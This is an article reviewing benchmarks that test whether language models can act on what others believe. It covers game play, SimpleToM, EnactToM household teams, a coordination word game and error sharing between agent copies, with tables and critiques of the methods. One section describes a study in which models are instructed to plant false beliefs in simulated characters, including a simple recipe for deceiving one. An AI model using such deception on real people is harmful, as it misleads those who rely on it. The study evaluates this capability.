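| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2-70B predicted nearly every move but played little better than at random. The distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted so poorly that it would have scored about half a point less per round if it had acted on its own predictions.

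Riemer and colleagues also told Llama-3-70B its opponent's next move. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, nearly three times that of the program, which had to learn the opponent's habit from scratch. At least some of the model's mistakes therefore came from choosing a response, rather than from predicting the opponent's move.

But the game involves no false beliefs, and a program can master it by counting moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what an agent can do, not by whether it represents a mind. A test of belief tracking needs a situation where the right action depends on what someone knows.

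*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) came closer with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. In a later update, GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time about whether the character knew the hidden fact, but 64.4% of the time about what the character would do next, such as whether Mary would pay for the chips or report the mould. When told that the character had done the expected thing, GPT-5 correctly judged this reasonable 40.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

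The 98.5% may overstate the model's ability, because the correct answer is always "no". Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on the same question but 22.1% on predicting behaviour. Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness often improved its predictions of behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, so it could use the information once the prompt drew attention to it. Predicting what Mary will do is still literal theory of mind in Riemer and colleagues' sense, because the model itself does not act.

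### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of AI agents on 300 tasks in simulated homes. Most teams have three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. In half the tasks, agents also have private goals.

At the end of each task, a program checks physical conditions, such as whether the fridge is open and the bowl is on the right table, and the team succeeds only if all of them hold. Each agent then answers a question about another agent's knowledge, such as what state agent 0 thinks the fridge is in, so both scores come from the same episode. To exclude tasks that were too hard for reasons other than missing information, the researchers first ran each task with all private information revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the agents still failed.

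In one failed episode, agent 0 knows that a picture frame belongs in cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but may not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is, but may not enter the room it is in. Agent 2 knows neither fact. While agent 0 spends 15 turns on other jobs, agent 1 guesses that the frame goes in cabinet 40 and sends agent 2 to put it there. Agent 0 names the right cabinet only when the episode is almost over.

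Each model attempted every task three times. The table gives average success per attempt.

| | Standard tasks, acting | Standard tasks, belief questions | Hard tasks, acting | Hard tasks, belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
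| Kimi-K2.5 (incomplete runs) | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (incomplete runs) | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (incomplete runs) | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard tasks, no model succeeded in all three attempts at any one task, although the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

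Their headline comparison sets one side's rate of success in all three attempts against the other's average over single attempts. When both are measured the same way, the gap on the hard tasks is still large, at 5.2% against 45.0% for single attempts and zero against 16.4% for all three. But the zero adds little information beyond the low average, because a team that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000 if its attempts were independent.

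The hard-task scores are also lower because of how Juneja and colleagues made the tasks. A coding agent wrote them after seeing examples of old tasks. For the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. The hard scores therefore don't measure how often models would fail at ordinary teamwork.

On the standard tasks, by contrast, both Gemini models scored higher on acting than on the belief questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well on both. The four models with complete runs averaged 27.9% on acting and 26.7% on the belief questions. On the hard tasks, their average was about 23 points lower on acting but about 24 points higher on the belief questions. Roughly half of the gap on the hard tasks thus comes from better answers about beliefs, which suggests that the two sets of belief questions were not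 equally difficult. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 tasks from each set, not the full 150. For the three models with incomplete runs, missing attempts counted as failures.

### What the failed household tasks leave unclear

Juneja and colleagues inspected 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. In seven, an agent shared a crucial fact too late. In eight, an agent acted but never made sure that a teammate who needed to know about the action had been informed. In others, an agent sent one of its limited messages to the wrong recipient or asked a partner to act in a room the partner could not enter.

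Some of these diagnoses are doubtful. In one example, an agent opens the fridge and tells nobody. Success depends only on the fridge being open, so the agent's silence alone cannot have made the task fail. In another, the shared goal requires an open fridge, but one agent's private goal requires a closed one, and that agent closes it. It may have understood its teammates and closed the fridge to follow its own instructions.

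The same scoring rule affects how we should judge a task's difficulty. A goal may include the condition that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. This condition provides a belief question but does not count towards success, so a team may be able to finish the physical work without nested reasoning.

The preliminary run with everything revealed rules out tasks that are physically impossible. But it also removes the need to decide what to say, to whom and when. An agent that knows exactly what its partners know could still plan its messages badly. To separate this problem from mistakes about what partners know, researchers could give every agent a correct list of who knows what while keeping the private facts private and the messages limited. If teams still failed, their main difficulty would be planning or communication.

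### Choosing the same word without talking

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) removed both the messages and the physical work. In their game, two copies of a model each play a character with a profession and see the same four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. To do this, they need a Schelling point, an option that each player picks because the other is likely to pick it too.

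Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other.

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel | The surgeon has only their own profession to go on, and the tailor can anticipate this |
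| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It does not depend on either profession |

The players also learn from the prompt who knows what. The words stay the same across the three versions while the players' information changes, so the versions work like a false-belief story and its controls. A model that always looks for a word connected with both professions would pass only the first version.

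Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game of the first two kinds. It performed poorly when neither player knew the other's profession, unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. In games where one player knew more, most of the other 13 models, many of them small, agreed on the expected word only about 20–30% of the time, compared with one in 16 (about 6%) for random choices. These failures usually occurred because the better-informed player overlooked what the other did not know.

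Rocca and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the models' written reasoning. In failed games where only one player knew the other's profession, the models most often made mistakes about the other player's knowledge or ignored it. But in many failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose different words. These cases are closer to a functional failure than most of EnactToM's examples, because the players had no messages to send or route to plan.

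The grader was also the best player, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its grades agree with people's. The study used only ten sets of words, and each model played against itself, so two copies could match because they shared a tendency.

The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". If the surgeon reasons the same way, they win, but the study counts their agreement as accidental.

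### Producing a belief in someone else

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test by asking the model to give Sally a particular belief rather than say what she believes. The model does this by moving objects and directing characters in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about where the marble is, the model could let her see it in the basket, send her out and then move it to the box. The characters do as they are told and believe what they observe. A program adapted from ExploreToM tracks every belief and checks whether the model has achieved its goal.

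The 600 tasks cover true and false beliefs up to the second order, and some require several beliefs at once. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version, with a story in which the goal has already been achieved and a question about each part of that goal. The model passes only if it answers every question correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

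| | Passed both | Passed only by answering | Passed only by acting | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |

By these counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of the tasks by answering but only 34% by acting. GPT-5 passed 77% by answering and 80% by acting. Ranking the two models by their answers alone would put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, even though it was much worse at acting.

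GPT-5's failures on the questions also did little to predict its failures on the matching tasks. It failed both versions of 28 tasks, compared with about 21 expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may have made them better at tasks in this format. Acting may also sometimes be easier than answering questions, because the model can choose a simple way to produce the belief, whereas the questions concern a story that somebody else has arranged. The three-step method for deceiving Sally works for many objects and rooms, so a model could also succeed by repeating it.

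After passing two simple tasks, forty people divided the 600 tasks among themselves, so each task had only one human attempt. They used a click-and-drag display, and GPT-5 was the only model that did better. People's success varied less across settings, such as a hotel or a military base, than that of any model that could do the false-belief tasks at all.

It was easier for both people and models to produce true beliefs in others than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this encouraging because harmful plans more often depend on deceiving someone. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, and a test that instructs a model to deceive cannot measure how often it would do so without being told to.

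### When several agents make the same mistake

The studies so far score one model or one team at a time. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) ask how accurate an agent's beliefs about its teammates must be before it should act on them. They argue that no level of accuracy is enough to certify a team in general, because the result also depends on how harmful mistakes are and whether they occur together.

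Even when an action depends on a single belief, the accuracy an agent needs depends on how much a wrong action loses. If a wrong action loses L times as much as a right one gains, acting yields a net gain on average only when accuracy exceeds L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, and 80% when the loss is four times as large.

Whether two agents make mistakes in the same cases affects how often both are wrong and how often at least one is. Suppose each agent judges whether John saw Mary move the chocolate, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and at least one is wrong in 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If they always err in the same cases, both figures are 20%.

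| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The team fails only if both agents are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| The team fails if either agent is wrong | 36% | 20% |

Suppose two agents are each 80% accurate. If either agent can warn John, the chance of failure rises from 4% when their errors are independent to 20% when they always make the same errors, because neither can then correct the other. If the plan needs both agents to be right, sharing errors lowers the chance of failure from 36% to 20%.

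Beaumaster and Schrater tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. They gave each player one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Five language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. The results below cover only players whose behaviour gave some evidence of their convention, and three copies of the same model judged each of them.

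| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

Individual errors fell by about two thirds, but joint misreadings fell by less than half. Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 protected against error only as well as 1.11 independent observers of the same accuracy would. Most of the remaining errors were on players that every copy misread. Reasoning with 13 times as many tokens did not make Opus more accurate on these players. Teams of different Claude models misread a player together 7.5% of the time, less often than three copies of Opus, although their members were less accurate on average.

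Accuracy can also be too strict a standard. In another task, a coordinator assigned workers to jobs using classifiers that were right only about half the time, well below the break-even level for independent errors. Acting on the classifiers' outputs still helped in 33 of 35 cases, because they almost never made the harmful kind of mistake.

Beaumaster and Schrater therefore estimate the benefit of acting from the cost of each error and of each pair of errors:

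benefit = b₀ + Σ qᵤcᵤ + Σ pᵤᵥIᵤᵥ

Here b₀ is the benefit when every belief is right, qᵤ is the chance that belief u is wrong, and cᵤ is the effect of that error alone. For each pair of beliefs u and v, pᵤᵥ is the chance that both are wrong, and Iᵤᵥ is the extra effect of both being wrong. If John misses the warning only when both agents are wrong, each c is 0 and I is −1, so the loss equals the chance that both are wrong, 4% or 20%.

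They tested this rule on 57 combinations of team and conditions, using half of each combination's games to make the decision and the other half to check it. In 20 random splits, the rule never approved a clearly harmful team, while an accuracy threshold approved about three per split. It also rejected slightly more teams that would have helped. The rule needs a simulator in which researchers can insert wrong beliefs, and it ignores effects that arise only when three or more beliefs are wrong together.

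The percentages may not apply to unexpected-transfer stories, because a hint convention is different from a belief about where an object is. But copies of a model given the same ambiguous sentence about what John saw could easily share an error in the same way. A study that reports only the average accuracy of step-level labels would not show whether copies share errors, even if it had recorded every label needed to measure this.

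### Combining actions with step-level labels

Step-level labels, like OmniToM's lists, show whether a model can state the right beliefs. An action can show whether those beliefs affect what the model does, but only if a different belief would call for a different action. For example, an agent that can send unlimited messages could succeed by telling everyone everything, without considering who already knows.

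The kitchen story could become such a test. Suppose John and Alice both need the chocolate, and an agent that saw Mary move it can message only one of them. If John left before the move and Alice stayed, the agent should message John. In a matched version where Alice leaves and John stays, it should message Alice. A program can work out the right recipient from the belief trace, and an agent that always messages John will fail one version.

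Recording the agent's belief just before it acts would narrow down the explanations.

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Right belief | The belief may have guided the action | The agent ignored the belief, or planned or communicated badly |
| Wrong belief | The agent was lucky, or followed a rule that works without the belief | The wrong belief may have caused the error |

In more complicated tasks, an agent can act wrongly for more reasons. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) asked small vision-language models to guide or mislead a partner through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Three of the 11 models mostly failed to move the agents enough to choose between two boxes, so their scores are almost no evidence of whether they understood the partner.

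EnactToM asks its belief questions after the episode, so an agent that realises only at turn 16 what its partner needed at turn 5 can still answer correctly. Asking before every message would show whether the agent knew in time, but the question might prompt it to consider its partner, as the reminders in SimpleToM did. Researchers could avoid this by copying the agent before each message and questioning only the copy.
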